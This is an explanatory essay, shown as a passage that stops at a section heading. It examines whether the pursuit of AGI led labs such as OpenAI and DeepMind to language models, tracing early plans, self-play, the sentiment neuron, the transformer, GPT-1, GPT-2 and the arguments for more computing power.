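# Does the goal of artificial general intelligence shape how language models are developed?

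## What would it mean for AGI to shape a technical agenda?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several leading AI companies say they exist to build it. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its 2018 Charter that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". These companies mainly make and sell language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train them further to answer, reason and act.

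People disagree about how the goal of AGI is connected to language models. Labs may have chosen language models, and kept paying for ever larger ones, because they thought this would lead to AGI. Or researchers may have found a method that worked and happened to suit the available chips, customers paid for the results, and labs described the work in terms of AGI afterwards. Both are explanations of a lab's technical agenda, which is the set of research problems, methods and experiments to which it gives its people and computing power.

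*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) credits the first use of the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. Neither Gubrud nor Legg had language models in particular in mind.

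### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes how developers train a model to predict the next token. They start with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. They feed it a passage, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula scores how much probability the network gave to the tokens that actually came next, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the real text slightly more likely. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats this process over a very large collection of text.

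The score is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave that token after seeing everything before it. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. For a single answer, the probability can also be calculated from the loss, as exp(−loss) (Du et al., 2024).

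Researchers often quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss, instead of the loss itself. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this to argue that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one such compressor on a very large body of data.

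Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, correctly label the figures log-perplexity, which is the loss itself; Stanciuc calls them perplexity, which cannot go below 1. Cotra and colleagues estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Over the whole period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics.

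*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a stage after pretraining called reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good outcomes. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, but the pretraining loss does not reflect any of this learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates how large the effect can be by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and Lorica credits much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

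Nothing in the loss formula refers to general intelligence, and an engineer improving the suggestions on a phone keyboard could minimise the same loss. So the formula cannot explain why a company would spend billions of dollars on lowering the loss, or why it would then train a good predictor to write software rather than, say, play board games. A goal might explain both choices, but only if it is specific enough to give a reason for doing some work over other work.

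### Three definitions and the work that follows from them

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A lab that took this definition literally would measure its systems against human workers. It would list occupations, weight them by their share of the economy, and train systems to do the tasks in them with little supervision. It would give high priority to programming and bookkeeping, and very little to chess.

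Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that a definition of this kind reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Such a definition also makes the goal's influence hard to trace. A company that cared only about revenue would pick many of the same tasks, because economically valuable work is work that somebody pays for. Under the Charter's definition, an AGI lab building a coding assistant looks just like a software company doing the same. An observer can distinguish the two motives only when they lead to different choices, as with research that no customer will pay for in the foreseeable future.

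Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took a much more abstract route. They surveyed expert definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent $\pi$ is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight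 is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to show how the measure behaves. Deep Blue collects a very high reward in the chess environment and almost none in any other, so its total is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in nearly every environment.

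This is the framework of reinforcement learning, as Legg and Hutter point out, and a lab guided by the definition would naturally train agents by reward in as many different simulated worlds as it could build. Legg and Hutter used rewards because an agent has to find out what its goal is, and a reward signal can convey this without language. They considered conveying the goal in words, as people usually do with each other, but decided that a good command of language was too much to assume of a machine.

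However, the definition does not exclude language models. It puts no limits on how an agent works inside, and an agent in unfamiliar environments needs to predict them well, which is the skill that pretraining develops. A lab also cannot simply optimise the formula, because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test is therefore not straightforward to build. Legg was by then at DeepMind, so the idea was present in an AGI lab, but more as a general direction than as a measurable target.

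*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that Legg and Hutter were right to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but wrong to justify their weighting of those environments by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If each task were weighted by its share of the wage bill instead of by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the sum would start to resemble the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, and quite different experiments would be useful.

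Other definitions take the breadth of human ability as the standard. *A Definition of AGI*, for instance, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

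The result is a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a single total, which changes a lab's incentives. Under the Charter, excellent programming can make up for poor social judgement if the market pays enough for programming. In a profile the poor judgement stays visible, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things that most people can do. A lab following their approach would work on its system's weakest faculties. It would also have to build new tests, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

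Suppose a lab has spare computing power for one project. It could train an agent to prepare company accounts, train one system to master hundreds of unfamiliar games, or give its model a memory that lasts from one month to the next. The accounting agent would come first under the Charter's definition, the games under Legg and Hutter's formula, and the memory under a human profile, if the model scores low on memory. The projects overlap, since a bookkeeper needs memory to do the job well, but their order of priority depends on the definition.

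A lab also doesn't always keep to one definition. On another page, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of the economy. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued that year gave AGI less weight than the Charter had. Anyone attributing a decision to the goal therefore has to ask which version the lab held at the time.

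### Where a goal can act, and what else could explain the work

The goal of AGI can lead researchers to choose a particular method. They may reason, for example, that a general system must learn from the whole written record, and so begin work they would not otherwise have begun. This is the most direct influence, and the one company histories tend to suggest.

The goal of AGI can also justify the expense of training. In its Charter, OpenAI expected to "marshal substantial resources", and the promise of AGI gives investors and directors a reason to fund a training run whose cost no current product would cover. If they fund it for that reason, the goal has shaped the agenda even if the method came from somewhere else.

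The goal of AGI can also shape a technical agenda by influencing what a lab measures. Between GPT-4o and o3, scores on hard reasoning problems rose sharply, while pretraining loss would have shown almost no progress. A lab that tracked the scores would have put more people on reinforcement learning than a lab that tracked only the loss. If a lab chose its measure because of a belief about what general intelligence consists of, the goal of AGI shaped its agenda.

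Finally, a company can use a goal to rank projects that compete for computing power. Chips used to train the next model cannot serve current customers at the same time. These decisions often reveal the most about a company's priorities, because some people inside the company will not get the computing power they want.

The rival explanations would leave different evidence. A technical byway is a line of work that someone began to solve a narrow technical problem, not to carry out a plan for AGI. Its early documents will describe that problem, and any grand purpose will appear later. If hardware drove the change, many labs will change course at about the same time, whatever their missions. Sara Hooker argued in 2021 that deep learning, the family of methods to which language models belong, revived in the 2010s largely because chips good at parallel processing had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin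 and colleagues extend this idea from methods to goals, arguing that luck, circumstances and incentives can lead researchers to adopt a goal that has little merit of its own. If they are right, the influence may partly run the other way, with labs describing AGI in terms that suit the machines they already have.

If customers drive the work, projects should follow revenue and end when the revenue stops. A sign of imitation is that one lab starts a project a few months after another lab succeeds with a similar one. But imitation is hard to distinguish from pursuit of AGI. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI turns out. A lab that believes this has a reason to copy a successful competitor because of its AGI goal, but a lab that only fears losing sales would copy the same thing.

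### What would count as evidence

Evidence that the goal of AGI shapes a lab's technical agenda is stronger the less likely we would be to see it if the goal had no effect. A mission statement is weak evidence because it is easy to publish and helps with hiring and fundraising, so a lab would publish one whether or not anyone consulted it when allocating chips. A choice that requires a sacrifice is better evidence, such as turning down a profitable contract or moving computing power from a popular product to research with no buyer.

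The date of a source matters for a similar reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that machine learning researchers tend to present exploratory findings as planned ones as a project goes on. The founders of a successful company face the same temptation on a larger scale. A plan written before the work began is stronger evidence than a memoir or an anniversary essay because hindsight can't have shaped it. The plan must also be specific, since one that lists six possible routes to AGI will match almost any outcome.

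The remaining test is to compare labs. If a lab without the goal of AGI does the same work under similar conditions, the goal was probably not necessary for that work. The order of events matters here too, since the lab without the goal may have copied the one that had it.

In a hypothetical case, a lab whose mission is AGI trains a very large language model, and its director later writes that this was always the path to AGI. That remark alone is almost no evidence that the goal shaped the lab's approach. However, the director had also written a memo two years before the training run, arguing that a general system must absorb what people know, that text is the cheapest record of it, and that the lab should build a model ten times larger than any in existence. Because the memo was written before the training run and specified the method, it supports the view that the goal led the lab to its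 approach.

The accounts also show that, in the year of the run, the lab gave the model 60 percent of its computing power and turned down a translation contract worth $40 million. Demand from existing customers cannot explain these choices, but expected demand from future customers might. If the director had also promised investors ten times the revenue within three years, the choices would look like an ordinary investment and would be weaker evidence that the lab was pursuing AGI.

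Now suppose that a year before the memo, an advertising company with no interest in AGI had trained the same kind of model to improve its search results, at a tenth of the size the memo proposed. The goal of AGI would then be a poor explanation for the lab's method, since the company used that method without the goal, and the director may even have borrowed it. The goal would still be a good explanation for the lab's spending on a larger model, because the company had the same chips and method but stopped at the smaller size. If the company had instead started six months after the lab published its results, its work would be little evidence about either the method or the spending, because nobody could tell whether it would have started without the lab's example.

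## Did the pursuit of AGI lead labs to language models?

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before they had a method for building it. In June 2015 Sam Altman, later a co-chair of the lab, proposed to Elon Musk that its mission be "to create the first general AI". Over the next three and a half years the founders repeatedly wrote down how they expected to get there, mostly discussing games and robots. During those years a few OpenAI researchers were training the predecessors of ChatGPT.

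### The plan of 2016

OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals in June of that year, six months after its launch. Altman, his co-chair Musk, research head Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Greg Brockman signed them.

OpenAI's first goal was to measure its progress. It planned to score how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments", which is almost Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence with a user added. The score would come from OpenAI Gym, the lab's collection of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. All the environments, including games, robot control and language tasks, would use the same format for observations and actions, so that a single agent could attempt them all.

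The other three goals were projects that the founders wrote they had chosen for their potential to raise the score. One team would get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. Another would build an agent that carries out complex tasks described in words and asks questions when the description is ambiguous. A third would train one agent to solve any game in the initial metric.

Here the goal influenced the technical agenda very directly. A definition of intelligence led to a measure, and the measure led to a list of projects, all written down near the start of the work.

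The plan also covered language. Systems trained on labelled examples could already answer questions, parse sentences and translate, but the founders saw no promising algorithm for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, which is roughly what people now use ChatGPT for. They expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for these tasks but did not say what the algorithms might be. A reader in 2016 could not have inferred from the goal that OpenAI would soon train a network to predict the next word of a very large collection of text.

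The founders also set aside a significant fraction of their research for ideas that did not fit their current worldview, a decision that turned out to matter more than any of the projects. They reasoned that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

### DeepMind's example

OpenAI named DeepMind's work as the inspiration for its games project. DeepMind, the older AGI lab, was founded in London in 2010, and its stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Its early programme was reinforcement learning in games.

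In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a system that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. They used the same network design and settings for every game, though they trained a separate copy on each. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ on screen $s$. After each move, the training algorithm shifts that estimate towards a target:

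$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the move just earned, $s'$ is the next screen, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a move earns 1 point, the best next move is estimated to be worth 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. Repeating this over millions of screens spreads information about rewards back to the moves that led to them. The system reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games.

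DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, three months before OpenAI published its goals. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then from self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play alone.

DeepMind's approach to language in these years resembled OpenAI's language goal. In 2017 Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues trained an agent in simulated rooms to fetch objects named in typed instructions, rewarding it when it brought the right one. The agent learned what words meant by acting on them. Both labs thought of intelligence as achieving goals in environments. On that view, this is a sensible way to teach language, and it was the first way both labs thought of.

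### Self-play as the expected route

Sutskever had been less committed to any one method in early 2016. Musk had suggested to him that "concepts" were the main thing left to work out. In an internal email from February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk, Sutskever replied that human-level AI would also require unsupervised learning (learning without labelled examples), transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task to do another) and lifetime learning. He thought the field lacked key ideas, and added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now."

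By mid-2017 Sutskever favoured self-play as a path to AGI. On 12 June he sent Musk the first of his fortnightly updates, with sections on computing power, the video game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, robotics, and "Self play as a key path to AGI". Dota 2 is played between two teams of five, but OpenAI was starting with a simpler version for one player a side, which Sutskever expected to solve in a month. The robotics team would use a simulated hand, and then a real one, to spin a pen, turn a Rubik's cube or rotate a pair of balls within six months.

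Sutskever argued that self-play adjusts its own difficulty. An agent that competes against its equals always faces a challenge it can just about meet, however capable it is, and it can keep winning only by becoming more intelligent "without bound". A game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so researchers get, in his words, "something out of nothing". The weakness of the argument is that competition only rewards abilities that help an agent win in the simulation. A Dota agent has no reason to learn what a lease is, or why people apologise. The emails don't explain how a simulation would come to contain such things.

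Language appears once in that update, under self-play. OpenAI was trying to get agents in a shared simulation to develop their own language. Sutskever did not mention a language model that he and four colleagues had presented in April, although he said he would report on "a few more cool smaller projects" when they produced significant results.

In July he wrote a longer email on what building AGI would take. He thought several ideas were still missing, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He expected that, given enough computing power, researchers would find the right algorithm within two to four more years "of experimenting with this compute in a competitive multiagent simulation". He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AIs would consistently win programming competitions and there would be convincing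 chatbots. Chatbots were a result he expected along the way and had no part in his account of how AGI would come about.

Brockman held the same view six months later. On 31 January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", which he thought Dota and AlphaGo had validated. He named AlphaZero and the one-against-one Dota agent as the two major demonstrations of working systems in the past five years, and listed eight other breakthroughs popular among practitioners, two of them in machine translation. He did not mention OpenAI's own language model or the transformer, the network design that nearly all later language models use. That April, Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that rapid improvement in the Dota agents was making people inside the lab worry that AGI was closer than they had thought.

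Altman's update to Musk in December 2018 still began with games. OpenAI would hold a final Dota tournament, declare one branch of reinforcement learning complete and have some of the team start on another. Altman then described demonstrations with the robot hand before writing, "We are also making fast progress on language." He hoped that the next year's models could write short stories and hold a good dialogue. After a redacted passage, he also hoped that "this unsupervised learning" would produce models that never misclassify an image a person would get right, which he thought would imply some conceptual understanding. So by the end of 2018 Altman connected unsupervised learning with something deeper than writing stories, though he still listed it after Dota and the robot hand.

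Almost all of these emails went to Musk, so they may give a distorted picture of OpenAI's work. He may simply have liked games and robots. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Brockman testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its researchers that "kids on the internet could do a better job of it". If Musk said this before June 2017, Sutskever had a good reason to leave language models out of his updates.

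However, Brockman's private journal supports the same conclusion as the emails. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces an entry from November 2017 in which Brockman was working out how to raise money. His hypothesis was "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world", where "5v5" is the full version of Dota. He was not writing for Musk, but he was thinking about donors, so the note is better evidence of what he expected to impress them than of his scientific views. Still, if he had expected a more important result, he would probably have written it down. OpenAI also chose these extracts to argue about who wanted a for-profit company, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of robots.

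A lab's agenda can also change for reasons unconnected with its mission. In the same document, OpenAI says that Musk asked the lab in early 2017 to help repair Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by his car company Tesla, and that Sutskever, Brockman and two colleagues then spent significant time on it.

### An experiment on Amazon reviews

The language model that Sutskever left out was mainly the work of Alec Radford, a young researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2016. Steven Levy told the story in *What OpenAI Really Wants*, a 2023 Wired article. Radford's first attempt, a language model trained on two billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, failed. His managers let him carry on because they thought he was talented. He had little computing power, so he switched to Amazon product reviews, a smaller and more uniform collection of text.

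OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes the experiment. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million reviews. It was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary of what it has read in a list of numbers, here 4,096 of them. Training took a month on four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most often used for neural networks. They then froze the network and asked whether its summary of a passage would reveal if the writer was pleased or annoyed. To find out, they trained a simple classifier on top:

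$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{4096} w_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th number in the network's summary, $w_i$ is its weight in the classifier, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into the probability that the passage is positive. Only $b$ and the weights $w_i$ are learned from labelled examples.

The classifier correctly classified 91.8 percent of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of labelled film-review sentences. The previous best was 90.2 percent. More strikingly, the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match one well-known earlier method and 232 to match the best earlier one, whereas both of those methods had used all 6,920.

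Radford and colleagues had also penalised the classifier for using many weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The classifier ended up using very few of the 4,096 numbers, and a single one carried almost all of the information about sentiment. When they fixed this "sentiment neuron" at a high value, the model wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a low value, it wrote unfavourable ones. The model was trained without sentiment labels, and it apparently learned to represent sentiment because the writer's mood helps predict the next letter.

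The researchers explained that labelling data by hand is expensive and that people had long wanted systems that could learn useful representations without labels. They had been exploring whether such representations might emerge "as a side effect of language modeling", and never mentioned AGI. They were "very surprised" by the result, and reported that the method did worse on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

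The project was also plainly small. Three months later Sutskever put OpenAI's cluster at 600 GPUs, so a training run on four of them would have used less than 1 percent of it. By then, each Dota experiment was using more than a thousand processor cores. Earlier trials on the reviews must have used some computing power too, but a lab could let one talented person pursue a project of this size without deciding that it mattered.

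### From translation to GPT-2

The other ingredient came from Google. On 12 June 2017, the day Sutskever sent Musk his first update, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues posted *Attention Is All You Need*. They were working on machine translation and objected to recurrent networks for a practical reason. These networks read words in order, so a computer cannot process the parts of a sentence at the same time, which wastes chips designed for parallel work.

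Their transformer dispenses with reading in order. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with every token's key, and uses the results to decide how much of each value to mix into its new representation of the token:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. $QK^{\top}$ is the table of comparison scores, and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the word "it" in "the dog slept because it was tired" were compared with only three words, and scored 2 for "dog", 0 for "slept" and 1 for "tired", the weights would be 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The information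 in the new representation of "it" would then come mostly from "dog". All of this is multiplication of large tables, which a GPU can do for every word at once.

The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was more than two points above any earlier system. Its largest version trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues hoped to extend the design to images, audio and video. They did not discuss general intelligence, and Google already had a translation service with hundreds of millions of users. In the previous section's terms, the transformer is a technical byway, with a design strongly influenced by the hardware.

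Radford told Levy that he made more progress with the transformer in two weeks than in the previous two years. In June 2018 he, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which introduced the model later known as GPT-1. It was a transformer with 12 layers and about 117 million weights. Because its task was to predict the next token, no token could attend to later ones. The team pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books.

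They then fine-tuned copies of the model, training them further on labelled examples of particular tasks. They minimised $L_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{text}}$, the task loss plus half the text-prediction loss, so that the model kept training on text prediction while it learned the task. Earlier systems often needed a specially designed network for each kind of problem. Radford and colleagues instead rewrote the problems as continuous text. For example, to test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator and added a small layer that predicted the answer from the model's final state.

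GPT-1 set a new record on 9 of 12 datasets. It beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points on choosing the right ending to a short story and by 5.7 on reading-comprehension questions from school examinations. In a side experiment, the researchers tested the pretrained model on several tasks without fine-tuning. Its performance rose steadily as pretraining went on, which showed that it was learning a little about many tasks just by predicting text.

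That side experiment became the main subject of *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), by Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues, which presented GPT-2. Now there is an explicit argument about generality. They described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and stated the difference in symbols. A system that performs one task estimates

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}),$$

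while a general system must do different things with the same input and so has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}).$$

They proposed that the task can be stated in words. Web pages contain translations introduced as translations, questions followed by answers, and articles followed by summaries. A model good enough at predicting such pages would have to identify the task from the text and perform it.

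In February 2019, two months after Altman had ranked language below Dota and robot hands, OpenAI published results from a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages and tested it without fine-tuning. The model set records on 7 of 8 tests of text prediction. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the 127,000 labelled examples on which those systems had trained. It translated English to French very poorly, with a BLEU score of 5, and its summaries were not much better than sentences picked at random from the article.

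### Byway or discovery

The plans from 2016 to 2018 are strong evidence that the pursuit of AGI did not lead labs to choose language models as a method, because they predate the results and name a different, specific route. Later recollections suggest otherwise. *Alec Radford*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the sentiment neuron made Sutskever think that a model trained on more varied text might map far more of the structure of meaning, and might eventually become a "learned core module" for superintelligence. Brockman told Levy that when Sutskever saw the transformer, he said it was what they had been waiting for. If Sutskever thought so at the time, he did not tell Musk. A month after the transformer appeared, he still expected the key algorithm to come from a multiagent simulation.

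Both could be true, since a researcher can be excited by a result and still rank it below his main project. Sutskever co-wrote both the sentiment paper and the GPT-1 paper, which he would not have done if he thought the work trivial. His email of February 2016 also gives the later story some support that doesn't depend on hindsight. In it he named unsupervised learning, transfer learning and language as obstacles to human-level AI, 14 months before Radford's model made progress on all three. He was therefore well placed to see why a sentiment classifier might matter.

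This suggests a different role for the goal. Perhaps the language model was a detour, and only a lab looking for general intelligence would have recognised what it had found and kept going. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, drew a similar lesson from Levy's article. It described the team as "taking shots in the dark" and credited their persistence through years of failure to their desire for AGI. OpenAI's 2016 goals fit this account, since the founders reserved effort for unfashionable ideas because they thought AGI would need ideas they did not yet have. A company with a product to improve might have stopped Radford after the Reddit model failed. But university departments and corporate research labs also let gifted people fail, and Levy attributes OpenAI's patience to Radford's talent.

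Wanting AGI was not enough to recognise the discovery. Musk wanted to beat Google to AGI, but by Brockman's account he saw an early model and called it stupid. Musk left the board in February 2018, four months before GPT-1, so the model was probably one of its cruder forerunners. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Brockman also testified that Musk belittled a researcher so badly that the person nearly left the field, and that this researcher later became a key figure behind ChatGPT. Brockman was a defendant recalling events from nearly a decade earlier, and his side gained from making Musk look ignorant. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has settled whether Brockman's account is accurate. If his memory is roughly right, the lab's most important backer shared its goal but nearly drove out one of the people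 it most needed.

DeepMind's history, more than OpenAI's, suggests that seeking AGI does not reliably lead researchers to see the promise of text prediction. DeepMind had pursued general intelligence for longer and had far more money, but it continued with games and did not publish a very large language model of its own, Gopher, until December 2021, nearly three years after GPT-2. The two labs began with much the same conception of intelligence and research programme, and they seem to have diverged on language because of a small group of people around Radford at OpenAI.

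Nor was the goal of AGI necessary for developing pretrained language models. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pretrained recurrent language models and fine-tuned them to classify text in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard, of the teaching organisation fast.ai, and Sebastian Ruder pretrained a model on Wikipedia articles and cut errors by 18 to 24 percent on most of the six text classification datasets they tested. A month later, a group led by Matthew Peters at the Allen Institute for AI improved the best results on six language tasks with representations taken from a pretrained language model. None of these groups needed a plan for AGI to think of pretraining, and all of them published before GPT-1, so they could not have taken the idea from it. Google released BERT, its own pretrained transformer, in October 2018. BERT beat GPT-1 on the standard tests, and Google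 was using it in its search engine within a year, though it may have been influenced by OpenAI's example.

GPT-2 offers stronger evidence that the pursuit of AGI led labs to language models. Howard, Ruder and Peters wanted better results on particular language tasks, as, mostly, did BERT's developers. Radford and colleagues gave up competitive scores on most tasks to show that one model could attempt many of them without training it for any of them. That choice makes much more sense if the aim is a general system than if it is a good translator or summariser.

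Even this idea had a precedent outside the AGI labs. In June 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce, a business software company, trained a single model on ten language tasks by phrasing each one as a question. The GPT-2 paper cites their work as evidence that the approach was possible. Salesforce's model learned from labelled examples of all ten tasks. OpenAI bet that a larger model could do without the labels, but it had no commercial reason to think so in early 2019, when GPT-2 scored only 5 BLEU on translation.

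## Did the AGI goal make labs scale language models further?

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3, which OpenAI published 15 months later, had 175 billion. In between, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each released a model larger than GPT-2, and none gave AGI as the reason. Language models would therefore have grown without the goal of AGI. The size of OpenAI's jump is harder to explain, but it came from a belief about computing power that the lab's leaders formed while working on video games.

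### From AGI to computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that massive clusters of computers help but "play a less important role" than ideas. By June 2017, in the emails that OpenAI later published, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

He gave an engineering reason. For years a lab with more processors could run more experiments at once but could not run a single large one much faster, so a university group could compete with Google. By 2017 several groups had learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, so they could make it 100 times larger and still finish in about the same time. OpenAI was already doing this for Dota 2, and later wrote that the game had shown how much more computing power it would need.

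On 12 July Sutskever turned this into an argument about AGI. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers struggle to keep longer experiments in their heads and improve them, and when training takes less time they just use a bigger model. He argued that hardware speed therefore limits what researchers can discover, just as physicists can't work out how the universe works with a particle accelerator that is too small. He wrote that "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI" on computers that are too slow, but he expected researchers with fast enough computers to find the missing ideas.

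He also told Musk that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for AGI.

Sutskever's argument is weaker than it looks because he counted only the successes. Many week-long experiments lead nowhere, and a lab could buy enough chips and still lack the right idea. But the email is unusually good evidence of motive, because he wrote it almost three years before GPT-3 and derived a specific spending plan from a claim about AGI. The main reason for caution is that he was asking a donor for money.

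The argument also applies to any method. Sutskever expected to use the computing power for self-play, but a lab that accepts his reasoning will want more chips whichever method looks most promising. The argument therefore still held after OpenAI moved from games to language.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had left to lead AI at Tesla, went further in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He suspected that computing power was "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that competitors could copy any published improvement almost immediately, so scale set the leaders apart. He doubted that OpenAI could raise enough money to compete with Google, and suggested attaching it to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk called this "exactly right" in a reply to the lab's leaders, which OpenAI (2024) published.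 Karpathy had a personal interest in the plan, since it would have brought OpenAI's researchers into the company where he ran AI.

Sutskever's and Karpathy's views would lead labs to act differently. A lab that thinks computing power is merely necessary should buy chips and keep looking for new algorithms, while one that thinks it may be sufficient should train a much larger model with its best existing algorithm. OpenAI took roughly the second approach with GPT-3.

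### A company designed to pay for AGI

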